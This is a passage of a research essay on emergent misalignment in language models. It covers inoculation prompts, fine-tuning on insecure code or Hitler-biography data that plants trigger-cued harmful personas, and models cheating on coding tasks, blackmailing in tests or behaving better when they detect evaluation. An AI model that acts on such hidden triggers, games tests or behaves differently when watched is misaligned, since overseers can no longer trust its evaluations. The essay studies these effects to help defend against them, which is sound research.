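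Tan and colleagues demonstrate this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers in the ordinary way learns both habits. If every example begins with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English. They did the same with the insecure code examples, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of them. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared.

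The instruction has to describe the behaviour. One that merely mentioned writing code for users did not help. Tan and colleagues suggest that describing the behaviour makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less.

They also found some emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The same instruction about malice reduced this misalignment. Liking bad recorder music isn't malicious, so if the training changed the model's character, people would have had trouble predicting which character it would adopt.

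This protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt only told them to be truthful. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. The inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When later prompts left out this instruction, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but some did so often when a prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

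This fits poorly with the idea that a model only draws sensible conclusions about its character, because the prompt ruled that character out. It seems more likely that the familiar words had become a cue. However, results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction worked much better.

### Does good conduct spread too?

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test so far. They trained two models with the same reinforcement learning for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, they continued training one model on the standard material and trained the other on conversations about health, rewarding good conduct such as honesty and caution.

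The health training improved the model's results on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects and made them significantly worse on one. The average improvement over all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. The model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. This is hard to explain by May's rule about common elements, unless the common element is as abstract as admitting that one doesn't know.

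The researchers also trained a model on good conduct in twelve areas, which improved its results on 44 of 53 evaluations. To check whether the reward caused this, they repeated the training with the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. Results did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they compared, whereas rewarding good conduct had improved results on seven of them.

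Part of the improvement came from more refusals, which rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations. But among cases that neither model refused, the model trained on good conduct still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The possibility that the model recognised the tests is harder to rule out. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used material from real users and 9.1 points across all 53, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have behaved better when a prompt looked like a test, or it may have had less room to improve in ordinary use.

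Kutasov and colleagues show that the way developers teach good conduct affects how far it spreads. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very similar to the test, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

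They then tried examples less similar to the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. But the advice had to be good. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

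Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training aimed at one test can therefore make a model's results on that test a worse predictor of its behaviour in other situations.

### How the accounts compare

The goal account explains CoinRun well, but it doesn't easily explain the results from training on insecure code. Writing flawed programs, praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice don't obviously serve a single goal. Defenders of the account could say that the model has a harmful goal and hides it when it might get caught. But the cues that triggered harmful behaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' study, such as asking for a Python string or mentioning a fishing trip, don't make the model less likely to get caught.

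Shard theory makes better sense of the cues, but it has more difficulty with the variety of misbehaviour they bring out. Training a model to write insecure code should make it more likely to do so in coding tasks, and perhaps in similar tasks, but it is not clear why it should lead to remarks about Nazis. The theory allows influences to generalise but doesn't specify how far. The spread from health conversations to coding is a problem for the same reason.

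The character account explains this variety best, and it also explains why a change of framing matters so much. On its own, though, it predicts more misalignment than was observed. By the malicious programmer calculation, 6,000 flawed programs should leave no doubt that the Assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o answered most questions normally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ a lot in the kinds they showed, so models may not all adopt the same malicious character.

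The evidence seems to best fit an explanation that combines both factors, where training changes the model's character and context affects how strongly that change shows. Dubiński and colleagues speak of "conditional personas". This explanation could fit almost any result, because one could add a new context whenever a prediction fails. It needs a way to tell in advance which contexts will count as similar.

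Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal response to each test question before the bad fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. But they needed scores from some questions after fine-tuning to predict the others, so the method can't yet forecast how a new model will respond.

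### Traits that training can create

These results resemble findings about human personality in some ways. Models show conditional patterns of behaviour, as the children at the summer camp did, and a model that does well on one kind of good conduct is only slightly more likely to do well on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of .107 between alignment evaluations, close to the .13 between situations at Carleton. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over 50 such evaluations would still correlate at about .86 with an average over 50 others.

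The health training improved nearly everything, even though the correlation was only .107. The correlation describes differences among existing models, while the experiment measures the effect of one particular change, so the correlation can be low even when training in one area improves others.

Training can also create correlations that were not there before. Suppose developers give half of a large group of models some training that raises every evaluation by one standard deviation. A correlation of .107 between two evaluations would rise to

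$$\frac{.107 + .25}{1 + .25} \approx .29$$

because the trained models would now tend to score higher on both. If the training raised every score by two standard deviations, the correlation would be .55. Personality psychologists can usually treat the links between people's traits as something to discover. With AI models, the links depend partly on what developers did, and a single sentence added to the training data can weaken them. An evaluator who learns from today's models that honesty about health goes with honesty in coding therefore can't assume the same of models trained in a different way.

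### Cheating for points

To separate the three accounts, researchers could train copies of a model to cheat for points on spreadsheet tasks, then test them in situations where the accounts disagree:

| Test after training | A goal of scoring points | Influences that spreadsheets activate | A dishonest character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate in which lying earns points | Lies | Argues honestly | Lies |
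| A spreadsheet task in which cheating loses points | Works honestly | Cheats | May cheat |
| A lonely user asks for advice, with no points at stake | Gives normal advice | Gives normal advice | May give harmful advice |

The researchers should tell the model how it can earn or lose points, so that a false belief about the scoring isn't mistaken for a difference in values. They should also repeat the tests with some feature of the spreadsheet prompts added, such as their layout. If the layout alone led the model to give harmful advice, the combination of character and context would be the best explanation.

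Researchers could then test the proposed cause by suppressing the toxic features during training. If the model still learned to cheat on spreadsheets but did not misbehave elsewhere, a change of character would be the likely reason for the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar method by Casademunt and colleagues, which uses a model's internal features during fine-tuning and cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models.

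*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart, rather than changing its character. To test this, the paper proposes training the model on harmful examples while preserving how it answers when asked to play various characters. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed intact, the training would have changed the Assistant without causing a general collapse.

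All of this would need many random seeds, models of several sizes and training answers of equal length, because the effect has often appeared or disappeared when such details changed. Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, rewarding honest work on spreadsheets and testing whether the model becomes more honest in the debate. Good conduct may not spread in the same way as bad conduct, and developers mostly need to know how good conduct spreads.
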